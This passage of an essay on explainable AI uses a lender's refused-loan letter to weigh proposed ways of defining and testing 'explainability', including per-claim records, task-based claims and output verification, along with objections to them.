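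| Post-hoc interpretability | Can a tester learn about the program by running a separate analysis? |
| Explainability of a result | Can the lender put together an account that answers this applicant's question? |
| Interpretability of an explanation | How well can she understand that account? |

This scheme covers more of the loan case than source, depth and scope do. The question about data could reveal that the late payment belongs to another customer, which even a perfect description of the program would not show. The last two questions help keep the lender from assuming that an applicant understood a letter just because someone wrote it.

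However, it still relies on the two disputed words, and a lender could shorten "post-hoc interpretability" to "interpretability" in a brochure. The term is also very broad. It covers both Shapley values and counterfactuals, so an applicant can't tell from the label that one of them may mislead her about how many problems she has to fix.

Zhong partly deals with this by requiring a record for every claim in an explanation, including the claim's source, assumptions and limitations. The record for a Shapley value would include the baseline. If the letter says "you can pay down your debt", the record would show whether anyone had checked that she could. If nobody had, Zhong would mark that part of the claim as unresolved.

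Keeping such records for every letter would be a lot of work, though a lender could reuse most of them. Different people might also fill them in differently. Zhong applied the scheme to three deliberately chosen methods, had no second person check the sorting, and did not run a user study. The definitions also describe capacities without guaranteeing that an explanation is true, so faithfulness needs a separate test.

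### Naming the task

The remaining repair is to specify what an explanation should enable someone to do, instead of asking whether a model is explainable. Jessica Hullman argues in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that explanations are a means to an end, and that the field has never properly established what they are supposed to do. As a result, techniques have become popular before critics exposed their blind spots.

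Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly ask researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. In their checklist for papers, they reject vague claims such as "helps trust". They suggest automatic measures as a cheaper complement to large user studies, which they don't expect every researcher to run. But researchers should first show that a measure predicts how well people do on a particular task. For example, before a lender scores its letters by word count, it should check that applicants understand shorter letters better.

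In the loan case, the lender could replace "our program is explainable" with a claim such as "After reading our letter, nine in ten refused applicants can name a change that would have got them the loan, and the program accepts their applications when we resubmit them with that change." An outsider could check both parts of this claim. Resubmitting the applications would also show whether Shapley values had led applicants to fix one problem when they had to fix both.

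This is the best of the four repairs for avoiding equivocation, because a claim about applicants is hard to confuse with a claim about the program's inner workings. But a lender can test only the tasks it has thought of, while an engineer who understands the program's steps can also handle unlisted ones, such as predicting what will happen when applicants start to have two late payments. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that understanding a model may itself be the goal, and exempt research that studies networks mainly for scientific reasons. Lenders also can't drop the general terms while laws use them, but they can state the task alongside them.

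Afroogh and colleagues go further and propose verifying a system's outputs instead of explaining them to users. They compare this to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. The comparison is reasonable for a patient who only wants a diagnosis to be right. But an applicant who is refused a loan could not use proof that the program usually predicts defaults correctly to discover another customer's late payment wrongly recorded in her file, or to learn what to change.

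### Whether several meanings do any harm

Someone might reply that none of these repairs is necessary, because many useful words have several meanings and people can avoid confusion by saying which one they intend. A lender's engineers, lawyers and customer service staff could each keep using "explainable" in their own way.

Stating a definition once may be enough within a single conversation, but claims pass from one person to another. An engineer might write, "The model is explainable, meaning we can compute SHAP scores for every decision." A manager's summary shortens this to "The model is explainable", and the customer service team then tells applicants that the bank understands how its system decides. Nobody lied, but the applicants have been told something false. The definition therefore has to be repeated whenever the claim is. "We have SHAP scores for every decision" would have been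 less likely to be distorted in the summary because it doesn't use the ambiguous word "explainable".

### Whether methods can come before definitions

Moshkovitz and colleagues also discuss the objection that researchers should keep inventing methods and let agreement on definitions come later. Engineers built successful deep neural networks before anyone had a good theory of them, and the theory is still incomplete. New methods can also help practitioners sooner than foundational work, and if existing methods are badly flawed, building a theory around them may waste time.

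The main reply is that deep learning had a clear measure of success. Researchers could see whether a new network made better predictions, so they could discard bad ideas without a theory. Explainability has no comparable measure, so more methods may only add to the confusion.

This reply is persuasive for methods meant to help people in general, but it doesn't apply equally to all research on explanation. In their own survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said explanation methods had helped significantly, and another 11 said they had helped moderately. This suggests some progress, although people who liked the methods may have been more likely to answer, and Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists can be enthusiastic about tools they misread.

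Researchers can also measure success once they choose a narrow task. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite tests of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features inside language models. Researchers tried to steer the models' behaviour with these features, but simpler methods worked better. The researchers had to specify what the features were for, but they could get this result without settling what "explainable" means.

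A definition also doesn't have to take years to develop. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise research on counterfactual explanations for stating a precise aim. Wachter and colleagues had expressed that aim as a formula, so later researchers could criticise the method for suggesting changes that people can't make, such as becoming younger.
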